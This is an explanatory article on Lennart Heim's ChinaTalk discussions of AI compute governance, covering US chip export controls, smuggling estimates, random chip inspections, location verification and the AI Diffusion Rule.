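# Lennart Heim's ChinaTalk conversations on AI computing power and chip export controls

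## The first conversation, February 2023: why computing power can be controlled

Lennart Heim studies computing power as a means of governing artificial intelligence. Since February 2023 he has appeared repeatedly on ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology hosted by Jordan Schneider. Their main subject is *compute*, the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. It comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres, and the United States restricts the sale of the best of these chips to China. In the first conversation Heim explained why a government might be able to control compute. In later ones he had to defend that view after events challenged it, above all the rise of Chinese models nearly as good as American ones.

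### The speakers and the series

The audio came out in February 2023 on Lawfare, a site about law and national security. There, in *AI Compute 101*, Schneider (2023) introduced Heim as a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. Schneider's co-host was Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry. Schneider had worked at the Chinese video company Kwai, the hedge fund Bridgewater and the consultancy Eurasia Group. An edited transcript followed later that month in two posts by Welch and Schneider, *AI Compute 101* (2023) and *Compute and the Future of US-China Relations* (2023).

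Heim co-wrote an article for the newsletter in July 2023. He returned as a guest at the turn of 2025, for ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, and again in January 2025. He wrote another article, this time alone, that April, and in August he joined the *EMERGENCY POD* on the sale of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

In 2023 Heim also worked with Epoch, a group that collects data on AI trends. By the start of 2025 he was leading the compute team at RAND, an American policy research institute. Undated profiles from GovAI and Just Security, both titled *Lennart Heim*, list him as an associate information scientist at RAND. According to the GovAI profile, he is also still an adjunct fellow there.

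### The October 2022 controls

Four months before the first conversation, on 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued new export controls on chips. Heim described them in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). The rules barred the sale to China of leading AI chips and of the equipment it would need to make its own, since a ban on chips achieves little if the buyer can build replacements. They defined a controlled chip by both how many operations it performs per second and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, with the limit on data exchange set at 600 gigabytes per second. The second measure was meant to exempt gaming cards and laptops, which nobody links together by the thousand. The rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then sold China versions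 with the same processing speed but a slower link of about 400 gigabytes per second, and Heim put the resulting handicap at 10%, perhaps 30%. He was more confident in the equipment controls than in the chip controls, which he called "more debatable". On balance he favoured the chip controls too, though he would have preferred a treaty.

### Why compute differs from data and algorithms

Heim starts from what he calls the AI production function, the list of things that go into making a model. It usually has three items, which Ben Buchanan, then on the US National Security Council, had popularised as the AI triad. Data is the text, images or video a model learns from. Algorithms are the methods of learning, written as code. Compute is the hardware that does the arithmetic. People sometimes want to add talent, but Heim treats it as something that improves the other three.

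Heim calls computing power *excludable*, the economists' term for a good whose owner can keep others from using it. Data and algorithms are digital, so a thief who gets into a company's network can copy them in seconds without depriving the owner of them, and any number of people can use the same copy at once. Researchers also share a great deal of both freely. But while one party's program fully occupies a chip, nobody else can use it, and the world's chips can run only so many programs at a time. Heim considered a hacker who breaks into a data centre to steal processing time. Operators keep their machines busy, at 80% or more by his estimate to Wiblin and Harris, so the hacker's program would crowd out a customer's and someone would investigate.

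Compute is also easy to count. The number of chips, multiplied by their speed and running time, limits the size of any model their owner could have trained. Heim gave the 80,000 Hours audience the example of a training run that needs roughly 5,000 chips for six months. An A100 performs at most about 312 trillion operations per second at the precision common in training, so 5,000 of them could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in half a year. Real training runs might reach 40% of that peak, or 10²⁵ operations, which is about the interview's figure for GPT-4. A regulator who knows a company's chip count could therefore rule out a model of that size without seeing the company's code. Algorithms and data can't be measured this way, because algorithms are ideas and a gigabyte of Wikipedia differs greatly in value from a gigabyte of Reddit.

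The third property is the concentration of the supply chain. Nvidia designs chips but does not make them. Heim estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can build. Agreement among the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan covers most of the cutting edge. Chips will always be physical objects that someone can count, but Heim calls the industry's concentration a "state of affairs" that could in theory change. He did not expect it to change soon.

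Schneider objected that people steal and smuggle physical things too, and Heim pointed out that a Chinese developer could rent chips in Arizona over the internet. Both problems came up again in later conversations. Heim argued that only specialised data-centre chips matter, so control need not be hopeless or oppressive just because there are chips in phones and even light bulbs. He guessed that data-centre chips make up less than 1% of all chips. Ordinary processors are so much less efficient at AI work that it would take perhaps a hundred times as many to replace them.

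A government that can control compute can use it to control AI only if the most capable models need the most compute. In 2023 the evidence for that was strong. Researchers had found that performance improved regularly as they added compute, a pattern known as scaling laws, and developers had acted on it. Heim and his colleagues at Epoch found that the compute used to train leading models had doubled every six months for ten years, while Moore's Law, the long-run trend in chip technology, gives a doubling every two years. Over a decade, the first rate multiplies compute about a million times and the second 32 times, so most of the growth had to come from more chips, chips better suited to the task, and more money. Heim estimated that PaLM, a large Google language model, would have cost $9 to 14 million to train at cloud prices, counting only the final run.

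Those sums now look small. In April 2025 Heim wrote of training clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips, whereas two chips had been enough in 2012. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the likely cost of training GPT-6 at $25 to 75 billion. Even the low end of this blogger's rough forecast is more than a thousand times the PaLM figure. In 2023 Heim had doubted that anyone would spend 1% of US GDP on a single model. The forecast is about 0.1% to 0.25% of a GDP of some $30 trillion.

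### Better algorithms and stolen models

Heim himself raises the most serious objection. He told Wiblin and Harris that if somebody finds a way to train a GPT-4 on a smartphone, control over data centres becomes useless. Less extreme improvements in methods happen all the time. In the first conversation, he cited an Epoch colleague's finding that better algorithms had contributed as much as more compute to progress in image recognition. Schneider added the example of Stable Diffusion, an openly published image generator that volunteers had running on an iPhone within months.

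Heim replied that the volunteers were *running* a finished model, which takes orders of magnitude less computation than training one, and that an efficient method helps those with many chips as much as those with few. At the turn of 2025 he added that ideas that save compute often come out of hundreds of large experiments, so the laboratory with more chips is also likely to find more of these ideas. But he conceded the main point, that any given capability gets easier to reach every year. A task that once took 500 hours of chip time might now take 100. Chip controls can therefore delay a particular capability but not keep it out of reach permanently. Rob Wiblin, his interviewer at 80,000 Hours, concluded that control over compute might be useful for only a decade or two. Heim claimed little more than that it gains time, and he insisted that it works only alongside other measures.

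Stealing a trained model is another way around the chip controls. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but the result is a file of some gigabytes or terabytes, and anyone who copies it avoids the whole expense of training. Heim thought such leaks completely undermine the export controls, and ideas leak even more easily than files. A guest at the right party in San Francisco could learn a method that multiplies the value of every chip back home. American laboratories had stopped publishing their methods, which hurt researchers elsewhere in the country, while foreign spies could still get in. Heim wanted the companies to begin with cheap security measures. Schneider doubted that any organisation could keep secrets from China for long, and feared that requiring clearances and restricting who could see which work would ruin the open research culture inside the laboratories.

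Theft weakens the case for controls less than it first seems to, because the thief still needs chips to run the model, a point that came up in the same conversation. Newer models "reason" by producing long chains of intermediate text, so an answer that once took one second of chip time may take ten. A stolen file and a modest number of chips would be enough for a hacking unit or a weapons laboratory, but not enough to serve a country.

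### DeepSeek and what a shortage does

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund. By the end of 2024, its models were close to OpenAI's, even though the United States had cut off China's access to the best chips two years earlier. Many people concluded that the controls had failed.

Heim called that conclusion mistaken. The first version of the rule was badly drawn, and he said the chips Nvidia designed to comply with it were just as effective as the banned ones. BIS took a year to fix the mistake, tightening the rule in October 2023. (The transcript names these chips as the "H800 and H800"; Heim's April 2025 article, *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, has the A800 and H800.) DeepSeek had also stocked up beforehand. Heim said it had reportedly acquired 20,000 A100s, but that number is doubtful. TBPN Digest's *RAND researcher on DeepSeek's real lesson* (2025), a summary of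 an interview with what appears to be Heim under a garbled name, puts the hedge fund's 2022 purchases at 5,000 to 10,000. Heim estimated that leading systems of the time used around 20,000 chips. If the lower count is right, the old stock would not have been enough for a run of that size, and the H800s allowed under the flawed rule become the more important part of the explanation.

Heim said export controls reduce the number and quality of chips a country can get over the years, but a country with fewer chips can still put enough of them together for one good model. Asked what it means to be short of compute, he said a laboratory with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and learns less. It can offer its model to perhaps one million users instead of ten million. Fewer users bring in less data and less revenue, so the laboratory buys fewer chips for the next round. As models begin to do research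 themselves, a rival with ten times the compute has in effect ten times the staff. In the April 2025 article, he compared China to a manufacturer with too few production lines, which can build a flagship product but not sell it widely. He put the American advantage in total compute at roughly ten to one and forecast that Chinese models would match American ones that year.

Miller pointed out that renting a chip reportedly cost less in China than in the United States, which is odd in a country short of chips. And apart from ByteDance, the big Chinese technology firms had not raised their spending on data centres the way Google and Microsoft had. He suggested that they feared a chatbot saying something about Xi Jinping, doubted that customers would pay, and remembered the government's crackdown on their industry. If so, part of the shortage came from the firms' own reluctance to invest, not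 from American rules. Heim granted that state subsidies could replace some of the missing revenue. However, executives at Chinese AI firms have since complained of a lack of advanced chips. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes one from Tencent's cloud computing unit, who in May 2025 named limited resources as the most severe problem.

### The gap in late 2026

Heim's forecast of near-parity has held up well, though it was a little early. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg's research arm put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. China Daily, a Chinese state media outlet, put the gap at around 3% by October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages need some caution, because two models that both approach the top score on a test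 will score alike whatever their real difference, and because outsiders can test only the models a company has released.

Estimates in months are less favorable to China. A Mozilla report puts the lag at four months for the models that Chinese firms let anyone download, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might grow to nine months, partly because of export controls.

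A rough calculation shows how a country with a tenth of the compute could be only months behind. If training compute at the frontier grows fourfold a year, the rate Heim gave in 2023, and better algorithms contribute another fourfold gain, effective compute grows sixteenfold a year. A developer with one tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods will then reach any given level log 10 / log 16 years after the leader, or about ten months. With one fifth of the compute, the lag is seven months. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because both growth rates are old and the one for algorithms is based on image recognition alone. Still, it suggests that a lag of four to nine months is about what a large shortage of chips should produce while the field moves this fast, and that near-parity on a leaderboard is poor evidence that the shortage has ended.

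Other factors shorten China's lag. National totals matter less than how much compute one company can gather for one model. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that even Google holds only about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. A Chinese effort that pooled its chips could catch up. Chinese firms may also be learning from American models. US agencies have accused six of them of training on those models' output, though analysts quoted by Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, see other explanations as well.

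The shortage itself looks real. In testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. The estimate covers one Chinese firm's output for one year and leaves out imports and old stock, so it does not replace Heim's ten-to-one ratio, but it also suggests a shortage.

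Heim's account of what a shortage does to an industry has fared less well. He wrote in April 2025 that China's lack of compute would deny it a diverse field of leading AI companies. Yet Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American champions. One possible explanation is that many of the Chinese firms publish their models for download. Users abroad run the models on their own chips, so a developer with too few data centres can still reach them. The developer earns less that way, but benchmark tables do not measure earnings and so cannot test that part of Heim's argument.

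## Chip smuggling and the proposal to inspect chips at random

In the February 2023 conversation, Schneider said he thought it wouldn't be very hard to divert part of Nvidia's output to a server farm in Guizhou. Heim answered that a serious AI effort needs far more chips than fit in a backpack, or under the fake baby bump of a smuggler then in the news. Schneider was unconvinced. He said that a lot of cocaine crosses every border in the world, and that a state ought to be able to smuggle chips at least as well.

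Miller thought this was the wrong comparison. Cocaine ends up with a million consumers, he said in the transcript by Welch and Schneider, but chips end up in maybe a hundred data centres, which are big enough to see from space. Heim added that production differs too, since he could probably make cocaine himself if he had to, but only TSMC's factories make A100s. Schneider replied that a manufacturer can sell to a hundred distributors, who sell to 10,000 or 100,000 buyers, before the chips come together again in one building.

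A satellite can find a data centre but can't show whose chips are inside, and American inspectors can't walk into one in Guizhou. It is easier to check the places where chips are supposed to be and see which ones are missing. Heim and Schneider worked out such a scheme five months later with Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

### The July 2023 proposal

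*How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) cited reports that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China and that the country's top nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained some. At the time, anyone could buy banned Nvidia chips on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media site. BIS relied mainly on licences, so it judged buyers before the sale. But a buyer could set up a new shell company in days, while officials might need years to discover where the goods had gone.

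Under the proposal, sellers would register every controlled chip with BIS under the unique number it receives in the factory. They would also report second-hand sales and any chips lost or destroyed. Each year BIS would then draw a small random sample from the register and visit the owners to see whether they still had the chips. It already made such visits for lithography machines, but it could never visit every one of the millions of controlled chips sold each year. (The same article proposed that cloud companies check the identity of their largest customers.)

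The article estimated that BIS would need to make 5,000 inspections a year, costing less than $5 million. These would give it over 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling chips by the thousand, the quantity needed to train a large model or run advanced missile simulations. Probably fewer than a dozen companies sold controlled chips, and inspectors could use those companies' existing maintenance networks.

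BIS was poorly equipped even for this. Only two of its enforcement staff were based in China, and its analysts could not use US trade data to follow controlled goods because the data and the export controls classified products differently. The article cited a recommendation by the think tank CSIS to give BIS another $44.6 million a year for better technology, about nine times the cost of the inspections. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, RAND consultant Jimmy Goodrich still described BIS's enforcement capability as quite limited. He said that without a list of where the chips and data centres were, checking them was like looking for a needle in a haystack.

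### What 5,000 inspections can find

Suppose a share *p* of all registered chips is missing and BIS checks *n* chips at random. Each check finds the chip in place with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* chips are in place is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 5,000 checks, the chance of finding one reaches 90% when about 0.046% of the chips are missing, which is 460 out of one million or 4,600 out of ten million.

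These numbers fit the article's claim about smuggling by the thousand, but the limit rises with the number of chips in the world. To be 90% sure of noticing 1,000 missing chips among ten million, BIS would need about 23,000 checks. One missing chip is also weak evidence of smuggling. If owners had lost or scrapped one chip in a thousand without telling anyone, 5,000 checks would find about five missing chips even if nobody had smuggled any.

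The budget is a bigger difficulty, since $5 million for 5,000 inspections is $1,000 each. That is little for a trip to a foreign data centre to look at a single chip, so inspectors would want to check many chips per visit, and then the formula no longer holds. If the chips were spread evenly over 1,000 sites and one owner had sold all the chips at one of them, 5,000 separate random checks would expose this with 99% probability. Checking 100 chips at each of 50 sites would expose it with only 5% probability, because inspectors would have to pick the right site.

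The formula also assumes that the register is honest, that the sample is random, and that nobody can deceive the inspectors. The January 2025 ChinaTalk episode discussed a data centre that passed an inspection and was later empty. Random checks would handle this better than a single announced visit. At 5,000 checks a year among ten million chips, a site with 10,000 chips could expect about five checks a year, at times its owner could not predict. But BIS might find the empty racks only months later, when the chips were already in China. It could then punish the seller and stop further deliveries, but it would not get the chips back.

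False registers are harder to deal with. A smuggler who controls a shell company can report chips as destroyed, or show an inspector somebody else's servers. BIS could ask for proof of destruction and read the number on each chip, but the $1,000 would also have to cover the time this takes.

### How much smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips with the combined processing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all AI compute in China and 3% of the world's.

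If 3% of registered chips were missing, 76 honest random checks would give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip, and 5,000 would find about 150. The 2023 proposal therefore included more than enough inspections to detect smuggling on the scale that followed. Its success would have depended on how reliable the registers and inspectors were.

Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach its figure. The first starts from chips leaving legitimate channels. Researchers added up allegations from indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, and reduced the total to account for claims that might be false or shipments that might not have arrived. They then scaled the result up to include undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of all smuggling is detected. This gave a median of about 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of black-market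 vendors in China by the chips each one sells in a year, which gave about 700,000. The researchers averaged random draws from the two distributions, with more weight on the first.

The estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI allowed for rates from 10% to 80%, and based its central value partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 300,000 detected H100 equivalents had in fact reached China, the total would be 375,000 at an 80% detection rate and three million at 10%.

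Earlier estimates look similar. CNAS put smuggling in 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk started from that figure and arrived at a cumulative 452,000 H100 equivalents, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI also took its ranges for vendors and sales largely from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. Only the count based on indictments and investigations is reasonably independent, and about nine tenths of it comes from two cases, involving Supermicro, an American server maker, and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

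Around the start of 2025, Heim said on ChinaTalk that smuggling still happened but that large volumes were much harder to get. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that smuggling then tripled, from 159,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. One reason was that Washington stopped legal sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, which made smuggling more profitable. Heim's larger claim about a shortage still holds, since even the central estimate leaves China with a small share of the world's compute. But counting only legal sales and Chinese production exaggerates that shortage.

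The effect on the race between models may be modest. If effective compute at the frontier grows sixteenfold a year, as in the rough calculation of China's lag above, a developer that lost a third of its compute would fall less than two months further behind. It would also lose a third of its capacity to serve users and run experiments, which by Heim's account matters more.

### The prosecutions

In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. In by far the largest case, prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China through brokers. Prosecutors say $510 million of servers arrived there in April and May 2025. Courts have not yet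 tested most of the allegations Epoch AI has collected. An exception is the much smaller Hao Global case, in which a plea deal covers 1,776 H100-class chips believed to have reached China.

According to the Supermicro indictment, the front company did not have room to store or use the servers it was buying. An inspector who compared the order with the building could have noticed that without any statistics. BIS put a hold on shipments to the company long before the charges became public.

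In another case, a broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia's rules required its staff to visit and check that the equipment was properly installed, which is a different job from checking whether the buyer may have it. Epoch AI counts William's chips as diverted and left out attempts known to have failed, so the visit does not seem to have prevented the sale.

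The evidence partly supports both sides of the cocaine argument. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors of banned chips in China in 2024, many selling only dozens at a time. This fits Schneider's prediction that the trade would have many mid-level sellers. But most of the known volume passed through a couple of large intermediaries, which is closer to Miller's picture, except that the place to look was a company in Southeast Asia rather than a data centre in China.

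### TSMC and Huawei

A register of finished chips cannot reveal a buyer who gets the silicon straight from the factory. TSMC made dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, that ended up in Huawei's Ascend AI processors after another Chinese company ordered them. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, the US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy controlled technology. The deception came to light in 2024, after the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's processors.

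Heim thought TSMC's engineers should have noticed. A chip manufacturer works from the complete layout of the design, and a large AI processor looks different from a phone chip or a washing machine controller. The case complicates the argument that a concentrated supply chain makes compute easy to control. Almost everything passes through one manufacturer, so a mistake there can release many chips at once. But a careful check there could have stopped the whole order, which inspectors in Malaysia could not do, however many there were.

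### The Megaspeed affair

For export controls, the important question about Megaspeed is whether its chips stayed where the company said they were.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to the joint statement on the Department of Justice website. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

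Five months after that inspection, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts how Bloomberg found the shipments in Malaysian trade records. Nvidia maintains that its ban never lapsed and that Commerce has since allowed it to send only parts and replacements. The imports show that neither the inspection nor the ban stopped the supply, though they do not prove that the chips went on to China.

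The stocktaking also went wrong. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites covered about 86,000. Nvidia nevertheless told Bloomberg that month that everything was where it should be. In December it said it had checked more warehouses, but not how many chips it found there. Stanciuc writes that two of the eight data centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware.

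If 50,000 of 136,000 chips were missing, checking ten chosen at random from the import records would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. Nvidia inspected the equivalent of 86,000 processors without settling the matter, because counting the chips in the building could not show whether others had been removed. This supports the central idea of the 2023 proposal, a register that the owner of the chips does not control. The case also shows why Nvidia may be unable to keep that register alone. Its chips pass through server makers before they reach a data centre, and Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the final users are "not my customers". Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he also said he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. A Justice Department official told them that the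 department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

Accounts differ on why Commerce halted its Megaspeed inquiry. The *New York Times* reported that Commerce stopped it after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026). According to unnamed sources in the timeline in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), the lawyer contacted BIS staff, who declined a meeting, and Commerce later paused the inquiry at the Justice Department's request. The joint statement does not mention the lawyer. House Democrats have asked Commerce what influence Nvidia had.

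Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for a different delay. He said in the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had wanted Megaspeed on an export control list for months. If so, a lack of information did not cause the delay, and more inspections would not have prevented it. By 1 December prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed. Since February 2025, Singapore has been conducting its own investigation into suspected false declarations in server purchases.

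### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

In January 2025, Heim explained how a chip could also report its own position. A computer at a known place sends the chip a signal, or ping, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways, and cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. The chip needs a secret key to identify itself, because otherwise another machine in the right place could answer for it.

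This would remove much of the travel cost of random inspections, and BIS could check every chip every day. It would not reveal who was using a chip over the internet. An owner could also disconnect the chip, so BIS would have to treat a failure to respond as a reason for a visit.

Heim saw location checks as a way to catch diversion from third countries. The AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licensing system under discussion in that episode, required these checks for large data centres in countries that were neither close allies nor adversaries, along with regular chip counts and a right for BIS to inspect. The checks would not catch diversion among chips that Nvidia has legally sold to China, because those chips are already where they are supposed to be. Beijing is still suspicious of them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20, and Chinese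 officials fear a kill switch that would let Washington turn chips off remotely. A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply, which does not require a kill switch, but a buyer cannot easily confirm that software which answers a foreign server can do nothing else.

The industry has given mixed answers on whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors a bill to impose them, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment on his claim. At the December hearing, Jensen Huang said the company had already deployed a system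 called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, though not every customer or country would accept it.

Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and in November negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip bills in the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The Chip Security Act had not become law by then.

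The committee's version would require exported chips to have a "security mechanism", but Commerce could choose which kind. The options include pings, "periodic on-site audits or inventories", and attestations by companies, which would depend on the same sort of assurance that Nvidia gave about Megaspeed. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the blogger Laiba Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that periodic audits need not be random. An owner who knows the date can prepare, so Rehman wants visits at random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so even if Congress passes the bill in December 2026, exporters might not have to comply until the end of 2027.

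## Cloud access, customer checks and the AI Diffusion Rule

A company in China can use a chip remotely for years while the chip stays where its seller registered it, and inspections and location checks would find nothing wrong. In February 2023 Heim said it was an open question what would keep Chinese developers from renting chips from Amazon or Microsoft once exports of the same chips to China stopped.

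At the time, very little stopped Chinese companies from renting controlled chips through the cloud. In January 2009 BIS had issued an advisory opinion that its export rules did not cover the supply of computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company could therefore sell a Chinese customer time on a chip that it could not legally ship to that customer. In the transcript by Welch and Schneider, Heim assumed that companies on the Entity List, at least, could not rent. But the article he co-wrote five months later reported that iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company blacklisted over human rights abuses, was legally renting controlled Nvidia chips this way.

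Miller added that Alibaba's data centres outside China could buy the controlled chips outright. Chinese firms had mostly stayed with their own data centres to keep their data private, and they still had A100s. Heim thought they might want American clouds in about five years, once the A100s had fallen behind. They turned to those clouds in less than two years. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel attributed much of that growth to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

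### Checking the customer

Heim argued in 2023 that compute providers should check what customers do with their compute. He said people once saw Facebook as just a platform but later held it responsible for its effects on society. He expected cloud companies to be held responsible too, and noted that Amazon had already stopped hosting the social network Parler.

Schneider doubted that companies so far from the end user could draw such lines. Facebook and Google had long had to decide what content to allow, while Amazon's cloud and the network company Cloudflare had treated content as other companies' responsibility. Cloudflare once stopped serving neo-Nazi sites, but then had no clear limit on what else to refuse. Nvidia is even further from the user, and Schneider would have been surprised if it found a way to prevent revenge porn.

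His doubt is about judging content, which a provider doesn't have to do to check who its customer is. In July 2023, US cloud companies had no official responsibility for how customers used their services, even if a customer was helping a foreign military. Schneider and colleagues proposed that month that these companies carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, like those US banks must make, on anyone renting large quantities of controlled chips. The checks would grow stricter with the number of chips and the estimated risk, and would be strictest for customers who wanted thousands at once. Few cloud customers need enough chips to notice the difference. Banks must also report large transactions and any that look criminal, and Schneider and colleagues suggested similar duties for cloud companies.

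The article opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because they would go to clouds outside the United States, which it argued the American government had no workable way to control. It also argued that renting allows finer distinctions than selling, because the chip stays on American soil and the provider can serve a retailer while refusing a weapons laboratory. Heim later compared cloud access to the banking system, where people get service on demand and the provider can cut them off, which is impossible with a chip already sold.

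Heim developed the idea with Janet Egan, a researcher who later joined CNAS, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They wanted a threshold that would change as frontier models grew. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that, if adopted, would require US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs.

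### Three questions about a chip

Around the start of 2025, Heim told ChinaTalk that control over compute raises three questions: where the chips are, who is using them, and for what. Inspections address the chips' location. Customer checks can help identify the users, a subject Heim had covered in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper from his time at GovAI. He was less confident about determining what the chips are used for, because a provider that knows its customer can't always monitor the models that customer trains.

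Even so, a provider knows more than a customer's name, because it has to record how many chips each customer uses and for how long in order to bill them. From that record it can estimate the largest model the customer could have trained, as a regulator could from a company's chip count. But it can't tell from the record whether the customer trained a smaller model, answered users' questions or simulated a missile. To find out, the provider would have to look at code and data that most companies have good reason to keep private, and a customer who objected could move to a provider that checks less.

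Shell companies are another weakness, because they take only days to set up. A customer could also split its order. If strict screening began at 1,000 chips, ten front companies could each rent 900 from different providers, or 9,000 in total. This would work badly for one large training run, in which the chips must constantly exchange data, but much better for serving users, because each copy of a finished model can run separately.

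Foreign providers could undermine the scheme. The article expressed hope that allies would adopt common standards, as governments had done against money laundering. It mentioned a fallback if Chinese cloud companies with data centres abroad refused to cooperate: Washington could attach conditions to chip exports. US policy later came to depend on such conditions.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

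In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It dealt mainly with the location of the chips and the companies that run them. In the January 2025 episode of ChinaTalk, Heim explained that it divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 friendly countries could buy chips freely. Most of the world was in the second group, which could buy chips under conditions. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo still could not buy any.

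Sellers could ship orders of up to about 1,700 H100 equivalents to countries in the second group without a licence, and only had to notify BIS. Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a cap of roughly 50,000 H100 equivalents per country. All exporters shared the cap, so Amazon could use up part of it before a competitor applied.

These limits were fairly generous by the standards of the time. At 40% of their peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second each, 1,700 H100s could perform about 10²⁵ operations in six months, close to the figure for GPT-4 in Heim's 80,000 Hours interview. A cluster of 50,000 could perform 10²⁶ in about two months. The rule also restricted the export of model weights, the numbers that training produces, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them. Jimmy Goodrich pointed out that the fastest supercomputer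 in the United States, which models nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 44,000 graphics processors. The limits would have allowed any second-group country to build one that size.

Companies that wanted more could apply to become verified end users, which BIS approves in advance. A company headquartered in the first group could obtain *universal* status and build across the second group with a single authorisation. A company from the second group, such as G42 of the United Arab Emirates, could obtain only *national* status and needed a new authorisation for each country. Both kinds of verified end user had to meet security standards meant to protect model weights from theft, in addition to the location checks and chip counts.

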